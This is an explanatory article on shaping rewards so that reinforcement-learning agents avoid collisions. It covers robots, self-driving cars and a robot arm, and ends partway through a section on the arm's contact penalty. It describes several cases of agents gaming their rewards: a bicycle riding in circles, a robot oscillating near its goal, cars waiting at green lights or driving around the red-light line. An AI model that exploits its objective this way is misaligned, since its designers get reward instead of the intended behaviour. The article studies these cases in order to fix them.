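# Enforcing behavioural preferences such as "avoid collisions" in reinforcement learning

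## How a reinforcement-learning agent is told to avoid collisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. Engineers apply reinforcement learning to robots, vehicles, power grids and game characters, usually where control rules are hard to write by hand.

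The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent normally cares about how it behaves as well as whether it finishes its task. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive without hitting anybody on the way. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, call this kind of requirement a behavioural preference, and "avoid collisions" is their leading example. Designers usually express it by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent hits an obstacle. This often works, but it fails often enough that a good deal of research has gone into alternatives. Much of the field rarely faces the problem because, as Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most studies report results on benchmarks that come with a reward function already written. A team building a real application has to write its own.

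### The robot and its reward

In *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017) trained a small wheeled robot in simulation to drive to a target among obstacles without a map, and then ran it in an office. Each attempt had a new random target. The state, $s_t$, consists of 14 numbers: ten laser distances spread over the half-circle in front of the robot, its last forward speed and turning rate, and the distance and angle to the target. The action, $a_t$, is the next forward speed (at most 0.5 metres per second) and turning rate.

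One attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule by which the agent acts: for each state it gives the probability of each action, and here a neural network computes it. After every action the agent receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ and the world moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

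$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $\psi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$.

Three further quantities measure how well the agent is doing along the way. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage:

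$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Suppose a wall stands a metre ahead of the robot, between it and the target, and the robot's expected return from there is 50. If the expected return is 60 after turning left and 20 after driving straight ahead, the advantages of these actions are +10 and −30. Many training methods work by making actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so a robot learns to avoid a wall only to the extent that its estimates of these advantages are accurate.

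The reward of Tai and colleagues has three cases, where $d_t$ is the distance to the target:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_{\text{arrive}} & \text{if the robot is close enough to the target} \\ r_{\text{collision}} & \text{if the smallest laser reading is below a threshold} \\ c_r\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The arrival reward is positive, the collision reward is negative, and the last line rewards the robot for each bit of progress. Arrival and collision both end the episode. *Curiosity-driven Exploration for Mapless Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same three terms. Other designs are simpler. In *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023), the robot gets +200 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision, and 0 if it has done neither after 500 steps. *Parallel Distributional Deep Reinforcement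 Learning for Mapless Navigation of Terrestrial Mobile Robots* (2024) also uses +200 and −20.

### What a penalty does: it sets a price

Suppose the robot can cut a corner. The shortcut raises its return by $g$, but with probability $p$ it ends in a crash, which lowers the return by $C$. The expected gain from cutting the corner is $g - pC$, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the shortcut whenever

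$$p < \frac{g}{C}$$

With $g = 2$ and $C = 100$, the agent accepts any crash probability below 2%. The designer probably never chose this threshold, which follows from two numbers that somebody picked for other reasons. The risk also accumulates, so a robot that passes ten such corners in an episode, each at a risk just under 2%, crashes in about 18% of its episodes.

The accepted risk also rises with the shortcut's gain. If the shortcut gains 4, the agent accepts a 4% risk under the same penalty. To limit the agent to one crash in 10,000 at $g = 2$, the designer needs $C = 20{,}000$, and no finite $C$ brings the accepted risk to zero. But with a very large $C$, the agent does best by standing still early in training, when nearly every attempt to drive ends in a crash.

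Under the published +200/−20 reward, a robot that idles for the whole episode gets 0. A robot that rushes for the goal and crashes with probability $p$ gets an expected reward of $200(1-p) - 20p$, ignoring the discount. This is positive, and so better than idling, whenever $p$ is below 200/220, or about 91%.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because there is usually a safer route to the same goal. Suppose a detour takes ten steps longer and never crashes, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The delay reduces the goal reward by about 9.6%, or 19 points. A crash on the short route loses 220 points, made up of the 20-point penalty and the 200 points that the robot can no longer earn because the episode is over. The robot therefore prefers the short route whenever its crash probability is below 19/220, or about 9%. Most of the deterrent comes from the lost goal reward, which is why the $C$ in the formula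 has to include everything lost in a crash, including later reward. The 2023 and 2024 papers present this reward as a simple one that keeps attention on the comparison of learning algorithms. It may be perfectly adequate for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how much a crash matters.

Here $p$ is the probability the agent can estimate from what it observes, so its observations can matter as much as the penalty. Anas, Ong and Malik (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, trained a robot among moving obstacles with +200 for reaching the goal and −200 for a collision. They also gave it the position and velocity of the obstacle most likely to hit it, chosen using an estimate of collision probability. When they removed that estimate, the robot still reached its targets, but it learned to detour around obstacles altogether and arrived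 much later. The full version reached the goal in all 40 test runs, ten in each of four kinds of crowd. That result is statistically compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 7%, so the test was too small to distinguish a robot that accepts a 2% risk from one that accepts none.

### Reward shaping and the bicycle that rode in circles

The progress term in the robot's reward is an example of reward shaping, in which designers supplement the reward for the outcome with rewards for behaviour that looks helpful. They do this because an agent rewarded only at the goal may take very long to reach it for the first time. Anas and colleagues found that their robot struggled to learn a good policy from the goal reward alone, and they added intermediate waypoints worth +200 each.

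An agent can also learn to collect shaping rewards instead of completing the task. The best-known example is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no punishment for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

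*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university lecture slides, quotes this episode and reduces it to a toy problem. An agent moves left or right along a short row of states. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the last step to the right reaches the goal and earns 100. If each step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right gives +2 and a step left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps right and back again. Without discounting, repeating this forever eventually earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

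The wheeled robot can have the same problem. Anas and colleagues gave theirs +1 whenever it had moved closer to the goal, another +1 whenever its heading had improved, and nothing for the opposite movements. They then had to subtract 2 points per step to stop it from collecting these bonuses by oscillating around the goal without reaching it. This works because the two bonuses add up to at most 2 points per step, so oscillating can never earn a net reward. But the deduction fixes only this loophole, and the designer has to notice it first.

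### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that Klassen's slides explain, worked out which shaping rewards are free of this problem. Assign to every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential; for the robot, potential could rise as the target gets closer. Then pay the agent, on each move from $s$ to $s'$, the discounted change in potential:

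$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is harmless, add up the shaped rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second step, discounted once, contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which cancels it, along with a new term $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which the third step cancels in turn. The sum collapses like a telescope, and only the two ends remain:

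$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t + F(s_t, s_{t+1})\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) \;-\; \Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends on where the episode started, which the agent can't influence. The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ tends to zero in a task that runs indefinitely with $\gamma < 1$ and a bounded potential. The shaped return is then the original return minus a constant. This constant is the same for every policy from a given start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the toy problem, such a scheme adds 3 for a step right and subtracts 3 for a step left, so a round trip reduces the return by 2, as it did without shaping.

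The same result holds in each state. Klassen's slides show that shaping changes the action value to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and the state value to $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. The advantage is the difference between the two, so the potential $\Phi(s)$ cancels and the advantage of every action is unchanged.

Shaping needs more care when episodes can end, and a collision ends the episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on the final state, and therefore on the agent's actions. In his counterexample, an episode can end in one of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10; the other gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000. The shaped rewards for entering them are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above 10/99 the agent prefers the state with zero reward. Setting the potential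 to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this.

The progress term in the usual robot reward, $c_r(d_{t-1} - d_t)$, is a change in potential (exactly if $\gamma = 1$). It penalises moving away from the target as much as it rewards moving closer, so circling earns nothing. But Tai and colleagues' robot keeps its accumulated progress reward when it crashes. If it starts 8 metres from the target and hits something 1 metre short, it has collected roughly $7c_r$, which offsets part of the collision penalty. A crash near the target therefore gives a higher total reward than a crash at the start, which probably nobody intended. Grześ's rule would cancel the accumulated potential on the last step, whether the robot crashed or reached the goal.

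Giving low potential to states near a wall does not change the best policy, so it cannot make the robot avoid the wall more than the original reward did. The robot loses reward as it approaches the wall and gets it back as it leaves, and the two cancel over the whole trip. Such a potential may still help the robot learn sooner where the walls are. A designer can create a collision penalty by deliberately breaking Grześ's rule. If crash states have a potential of $-C$ and every other state has zero, the agent loses $\gamma C$ when it hits something. This loss is never cancelled, so it changes the ranking of policies in favour of those that avoid collisions.

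Shaping that is safe in the sense of Ng, Harada and Russell can speed up learning, but adding a preference requires changing the objective. They proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any addition to the reward that is not potential-based may lead to worse policies in some problem. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of reward changes that do so. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it that starts from different initial guesses of $Q$. A potential is therefore a hint about where to look first, and Ng, Harada and Russell report that it can substantially reduce learning time. Shaping can also affect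 which policy the agent ends with in practice, since their theorem concerns the best policy, which a real agent with a neural network and a finite training budget may never find.

### Limits on cost, and where episodes start

There are two other places to put a preference. One is a limit that stands outside the reward. The set-up so far, with its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount, is a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost signal $c(s,a)$, which is 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and a limit $l$ that the designer states in advance:

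$$\max_\pi\ \psi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le l$$

A policy is feasible if it keeps every cost under its limit, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest return. If a collision ends the episode and costs are undiscounted, the expected cost is the probability of a crash per episode. Then $l = 0.01$ means at most one crash in a hundred episodes, whether a shortcut is worth 2 points or 200. Choosing a penalty with the same effect would require knowing in advance what every shortcut is worth. The limit applies to an average, though, so the agent may still use all its permitted crashes on the corner that yields the most reward. Marzari and colleagues also warn that an arbitrarily small limit can produce a policy that fails at the task. Algorithms commonly enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight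 that they adjust automatically during training.

A designer with a simulator can also change where training episodes start. The restart distribution, $\rho$, gives the probability of starting in each state, and it is usually uniform, so every state is equally likely. Marzari and colleagues argue that this makes collisions hard to learn from, because the agent needs many collisions around the same state and uniform restarts scatter them. Suppose one start in 200 puts the robot at a narrow gap, and the robot misjudges the gap one time in ten. Then 10,000 episodes yield about five collisions from those starts. The designer could instead restart the agent near its past collisions.

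Experiments by Tai and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained the same robot with the same reward in two simulated rooms, one of which had obstacles closer together around the robot's starting position and produced more collisions during training. The policy trained in that room drove more smoothly, seemed more sensitive to obstacles, and later completed the course in a real office without hitting anything. The policy trained in the other room could not finish the real course in preliminary tests. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just two rooms and they differed in layout as well as in the number of collisions.

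### Three ways for the preference to fail

An agent can fail to follow a preference such as "avoid collisions" because the reward describes the wrong behaviour, the reward's terms have the wrong weights, or the agent sees too few violations to learn from them.

The simpler robot rewards above are wrong if the designer wants the robot to keep a comfortable distance from people. They register a collision only when a sensor reads less than 0.12 metres. A robot that passes a person's ankle at 0.13 metres receives no penalty, and increasing the collision penalty gives it no incentive to stay half a metre away. The designer has to add a term for distance to the reward.

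Weights are wrong when one reward or penalty is out of proportion to another, as with the 20-point penalty and the 200-point goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give another example, in which a bicycle agent earns a bonus for staying balanced. The accumulated bonus may outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep riding in circles. Scaling the two rewards carefully could fix this, though according to the slides it is tricky in practice.

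Wrong terms and wrong weights are not always easy to tell apart. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward had no penalty for riding away, which looks like a missing term. But in Klassen's toy version, a smaller bonus would also have fixed the problem, because with a bonus of less than 2 points per step to the right, the penalty for moving makes shuttling back and forth lose points overall.

When training includes too few collisions for the agent to learn from, the reward itself may be entirely right. To check, a designer can record driving she would be happy with, perhaps her own, and compute its average return over many episodes under the reward. If that return is higher than the trained agent's, good driving already earns more reward and training failed to find it, whether for lack of collisions or for some other reason. If it is lower, the agent is doing what the reward specifies. The designer can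 then try other weights on the same recordings, and if no weights give the good driving the higher return, the reward lacks a term. Raising the collision penalty, the natural first response to a robot that keeps crashing, fixes only wrong weights.

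## Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

A designer can find some faults in a reward before training by writing down a few possible drives and adding up the reward for each. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 closely. Only one of the ten gave its full reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

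### Paying for a style of driving

One of their checks looks for reward shaping. They hold that a reward should measure outcomes, such as arrival or damage, and leave the agent to work out how to achieve good ones. They judged that 13 of the 19 papers broke this rule, and that two more arguably did. Some rewards gave the car points for staying near the centre of its lane, passing other vehicles, keeping away from them or steering straight, and one penalised changing lanes. These rewards can encourage bad driving. For example, a car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

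Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, but none of these discussed this guarantee or separated the shaping terms from the real objective. One team that trained a car for a racing game reported that the car missed the best racing line because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Whether a reward term is shaping or a real objective is partly a matter of judgement. A fuel term can also conflict with avoiding a crash, since accelerating out of danger burns fuel. Knox and colleagues answer that people want to save fuel for its own sake, so trading some of it against other aims is legitimate, and that a sensibly weighted fuel term would hardly affect the number of crashes. A central position in the lane, by contrast, is only a means to good driving, and an agent that pursues it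 hard enough may drive worse.

### A crash halfway against a parked car

Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

A driving reward ranks a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked whenever the reward for the first half exceeds the collision penalty. Suppose a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 20 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway along a 10 km route, it has earned 50 points and keeps 30, while a parked car has 0. The same crash halfway along a 2 km route leaves it with −10, so a reward can rank staying parked above crashing on short routes but not on long ones.

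Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would probably favour the crash even more, because the reward for progress comes before the crash penalty and so is discounted less.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still tolerate a great deal of risk. If a crash is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than arriving, there must be some probability of arriving at which driving and parking are equally good. Call this probability $p$, and write $G$ for the return of each drive:

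$$p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the indifference point:

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

If a reward function gives +10 for arriving, −5 for a trip that ends in a crash and 0 for staying parked, driving earns more on average than parking as long as the car arrives on more than $p = 5/15 = 1/3$ of its trips.

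To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. For every trip that ends in a crash there are $p/(1-p)$ completed trips. A completed trip covers the whole route, of length $D$, and a crash halfway covers half of it:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) D$$

With $p = 1/3$, the car completes one trip for every two crashes. On a 10 km route, that is 5 km of completed trips per crash, plus the 5 km driven before the crash, so a car that crashes once every 10 km is acceptable under this reward.

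Under all nine published rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would earn more than a parked car. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still earn more than a parked one. The seven rewards that ranked the crash above parking have no indifference point, meaning no crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same, because a car that crashed on every trip would still earn more than a parked one.

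The human figures are rough. Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes for 16- and 17-year-olds and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at an illegal blood alcohol level. Police reports also miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers, but also a study with one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The difference is a factor of 33, which is large but far less than 2,000. A better objection is that one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, and Knox and colleagues accept that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

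By the same formula, a reward that required 829,000 km per crash on the 10 km route, with +10 for arriving, would need a return of about −829,000 for a trip that ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could find such numbers by expressing every term of the reward in money, though they knew of no driving research that had trained on a reward of this kind. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020, which equals the value of 580,000 trips if each is worth $20 to its passenger.

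### Why the penalties stayed low

One objection is that a penalty of 829,000 points would teach the car not to move, just as a very large penalty would stop the wheeled robot from moving. A car that stays parked gains no driving experience, so it never improves.

Knox and colleagues reply that the true penalty is part of the task, so it should not depend on how well the current agent drives. The designer can start training with a small penalty and raise it gradually to its true value. In the example above, a crash return of −5 makes driving worthwhile once the car arrives on a third of its trips. At −90 it has to arrive on 90% of them, at −990 on 99%, and at −9,990 on 99.9%. If the designer raises the penalty only when the agent drives well enough for the next value, driving always earns more than parking. The agent finishes training on the true reward, so the earlier values don't affect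 which policy is best in the end. The designer could also start with a policy that can already drive.

This is a reasonable answer, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and listed a demonstration as future work. Someone also has to decide when to raise the penalty, although some methods now adjust such weights automatically.

The low penalties probably result largely from how the teams chose them. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or terms, repeating this until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. A team whose car stays parked will presumably lower the collision penalty until the car moves.

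A reward tuned this way suits the learning algorithm and training time used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams then train for longer with the final reward, which gives the agent time to find behaviour that nobody saw during tuning. If a team then compares several algorithms, the one it used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

Knox and colleagues accept designing rewards by trial and error when the designer is tuning a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, or when watching the agent teaches the designer something about what she wants. Trial and error also helps designers remove loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no blatant ones in the driving papers, such as a car circling to collect progress reward, and they think the teams had probably noticed and removed them.

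### The usual ingredients in 2024

By 2024 most driving rewards were still weighted sums of this kind. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, sorted the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term, which they cite from a dozen papers, is a fixed penalty for any collision. Designers set its size by hand, and it makes a slow scrape as bad as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative makes the penalty grow with the car's speed $v$, where $x$ sets its overall size:

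$$r = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

With speed in metres per second, a collision at 14 m/s (50 km/h) costs about 44 times as much as one at 2 m/s.

Like the wheeled robot's reward, both versions leave near misses unpenalised. Some rewards therefore penalise the agent when the time to collision falls below a threshold. The time to collision is roughly the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed its motion. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining this penalty with a collision penalty that depends on severity.

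This looks like shaping by the standard of Knox and colleagues, whose examples of shaping include rewards for keeping away from other vehicles. But they also want rewards to cover the passenger's experience, and they mention the fear people feel when a driver brakes late. If the designer cares about that fear, a near miss is a bad outcome in itself and belongs in the true reward.

Progress terms can also cause crashes less obviously, by penalising waiting rather than rewarding distance. Abouelazm and colleagues, drawing on Knox and colleagues, describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the car loses 1 point for every second it waits and 100 points for a collision that ends the episode, driving into the obstacle scores higher whenever the wait would exceed 100 seconds.

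### Paying only for the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, went in the opposite direction and removed most of the terms. Their planner, also called CaRL, learned in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it received the true positions of everything around it. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t \; - \; T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. The factors $p_t$ are soft penalties, each normally equal to 1 but lower while the car does something like speeding. If the car covers 0.2% of the route in a step while one factor is 0.5, it earns 0.1 points. A collision ends the episode and subtracts $T = 1$ from the reward.

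As with the wheeled robot that earned +200 for arriving, most of the deterrent is the reward the car can no longer earn after a crash. A car that crashes halfway earns 51 fewer points than one that finishes the route, but after 95% of the route the difference is only 6. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty $T$ small so that it does not stop the agent from starting to drive.

Jaeger and colleagues had a practical reason for preferring a simple reward. An earlier planner, Roach, used a sum of terms for the right speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules calculated at every step. When they trained with that reward, the car sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It earned the full speed reward for standing still at a red light, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time, so it stayed put through the green and waited for the next red.

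The Roach reward also failed when the batch size, the number of samples used for each network update, increased from 256 to 1,024. The driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, fell from 34 to 2 with the Roach reward but rose from 21 to 38 with the simple reward. Larger batches allow more simulators to run in parallel, and CaRL reached a score of 64 with 300 million samples.

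CaRL collided far less often than Roach. On the benchmark's measure, its collision rate was 0.36 with vehicles and 0.01 with pedestrians, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach. But CaRL had 30 times as much training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward. When both rewards were tested with the same amount of data, each at the batch size that suited it better, CaRL's reward led to a driving score of 38 and Roach's to 34, with standard deviations of 3 and 7 between training runs. The main benefit of CaRL's simple reward seems to be that it kept working at a larger scale.

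A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still had fewer collisions than CaRL (0.18 with vehicles and none with pedestrians), but it drove more slowly and received advance information about the test scenarios. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, CaRL scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions when the other vehicles followed their recordings and 97.1 when they reacted. CaRL beat the purely learned planners in the comparison, but the best rule-based planner scored slightly higher, at 98.1 and 97.9.

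### Drivers with different penalties

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, trained a driving network with many sets of reward weights instead of choosing one. Their simulator, Gigaflow, uses self-play, in which one neural network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from the experience of all of them. The reward combines reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms. The network observes the weights of the driver it controls but not those of the others, so it learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly, and to cope with other drivers of both kinds. After training, an engineer can make it drive more carefully by changing the weights it receives as input.

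Training covered 1.6 billion km. With the weights set for safety in every vehicle, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the US figure of 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is biased in the policy's favour because every other driver was a copy of it, also set for safety, and the simulation left out most of the difficulty of seeing the road through sensors.

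Tests with traffic based on recordings are more informative. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's driving data, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, or about 0.4%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided five. In 41.7% of them, the scenario began with vehicles or pedestrians already in contact, and in 55.6% the other simulated drivers made the crash unavoidable. The researchers also judged that the policy was not at fault in any of its 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. They were assessing their own system, but they published videos of every case.

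Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce this work on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and published every term of their reward. A vehicle gets 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. If it hits another vehicle at speed $v$, in metres per second, it receives

$$r = -C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

The weight $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1 for each driver. For drivers with $C$ of at least 0.5, a collision also ends the drive.

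Randomising the weights shows how a penalty affects behaviour, since drivers with every value of $C$ share the same roads. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of vehicle pairs include one. When one driver in a pair had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference, presumably because a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one.

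The penalty for hitting the edge of the road had a separate random weight. Drivers with very low weights left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. Sisask and colleagues suspect that drivers gain little from hitting the edge once the weight is that high.

Their policies collided more often in Waymax than Gigaflow's did, at rates of 2.2% and 4.3% for two kinds of network. This is weak evidence against the reward, because the networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. In CARLA, the better network collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow's policy.

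### A plain reward and half an hour of human driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned terms in it and object to the work of tuning them. Their own reward has two terms, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To make the car drive like a person, they train a small network to imitate recorded human drivers, then penalise the agent during self-play when its action probabilities differ from the imitator's.

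They tested the trained agent among vehicles that replayed recorded human drives and did not react to it. Without human data, the agent caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios and tended to squeeze through narrow gaps. The collision rate fell to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data and 0.6% with three hours. But the agent also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios with 30 minutes of data compared with 0.6% without any. The share of trips completed without either kind of failure stayed at about 97%. Human data made the agent better at dealing with other drivers but, on this evidence, not safer overall.

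### The parked car again

Knox and colleagues' calculations also apply to these newer rewards. The table leaves out discounting and soft penalties. For the self-play reward of Sisask and colleagues, it includes only a route of eight waypoints and a crash at 50 km/h. The last column gives the share of trips that can end in a crash before staying parked becomes the better choice.

| Reward | Arrive | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Crashes accepted |
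|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route completion, $T = 1$ | 100 | 49 | 0 | 100% |
| Self-play, $C = 1$ | 2 | −1.4 | 0 | 59% |
| Self-play, $C = 0.1$ | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| Goal +1, collision −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |

The rewards of 2025 and 2026 are therefore about as lenient as the ones Knox and colleagues criticised, yet the agents trained on them crash in at most a few per cent of scenarios. This is because a car on the road can usually avoid a crash by braking or steering while losing very little reward, so staying parked is rarely the only safe alternative. An indifference point is thus a poor predictor of how often a trained agent will crash.

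This matters more when the safe choice is to refuse the trip, as people sometimes do in a storm. Suppose one car completes 80% of its routes and declines the rest because it cannot handle them. Another completes the same 80% but crashes halfway through each of the rest. Under CaRL's reward, the first car averages 80 points and the second 89.8, so anyone choosing between them by return would pick the one that crashes.

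CARLA's driving score has the same fault, because a parked car completes none of its route and scores zero. Jaeger and colleagues matched their reward to that score so that the best policy for one would be the best for the other. This gives them a principled way to choose terms and weights, but any fault in the score also becomes a fault in the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, and CaRL's reward applies the same penalty, $T = 1$, to both.

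Some faults show up only after training. Sisask and colleagues penalised vehicles for crossing a line at each red light, but the line covered only the lane that enters the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. A bigger penalty would have given it more reason to do this. Sisask and colleagues propose penalising vehicles for driving through the junction while the light is red. This is still trial and error, but Knox and colleagues accept this kind because it brings the reward closer to what the designers wanted.

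## A robot arm that learns to graze the obstacle

Raising a penalty does little good when the penalty is for the wrong event, as with the cars that drove around the red-light line. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars. When the reward penalised only contact, the arm cleared the pillars by about a centimetre, and it hit them once they were slightly thicker than in training. When the reward also penalised coming close, the clearance rose to almost five centimetres. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026 and covers one simulated task, but Hao trained each main version 30 times and published his code.

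### Two pillars the arm cannot observe

The arm is a Franka Emika Panda, a research robot with seven joints. The agent steers only the arm's tip, which moves up to 5 cm per step. An episode ends when the tip comes within 3 cm of the goal, or after 100 steps. Two pillars, 21 cm tall and 3 cm in radius, are placed so that at least one blocks the straight line from the start to any goal.

The policy observes nine numbers, three each for the tip's position, the tip's velocity and the goal's position. None of them describes the pillars. The pillars stand in the same two places in every episode, so the agent can still learn roughly where they are from its collisions. It can't observe their radius, or the random drift of up to 15 mm in their position. Hao chose this set-up because in real work cells the arm itself, or some other object, often hides an obstacle from the sensors.

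At each step, the reward subtracts the agent's distance to the goal in metres, 0.05 for time, and 0.2 if the tip is inside a pillar. Reaching the goal earns 5, and smaller terms encourage progress and smooth movement. The simulated pillars aren't solid, so the tip can pass through one and the episode continues. Hao allowed this because in preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the agent with only a contact penalty eventually collided every time.

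The agent can therefore lose less reward by going through a pillar than by going around it. If going around takes one extra step, and the agent spends that step 20 cm from the goal, it loses 0.25 (0.20 for distance and 0.05 for time), while a step inside the pillar adds a penalty of only 0.2.

Hao trained every policy with 3 cm pillars and then tested it on 50 goals with pillars of six sizes, from 3 to 5.5 cm in radius. His main measure is safe success, the share of attempts in which the tip reaches the goal without touching a pillar.

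### Why the best path touches the surface

Write $d$ for the clearance, the horizontal distance from the tip to the surface of a pillar, which is negative inside it. The contact penalty is

$$\text{penalty}(d) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

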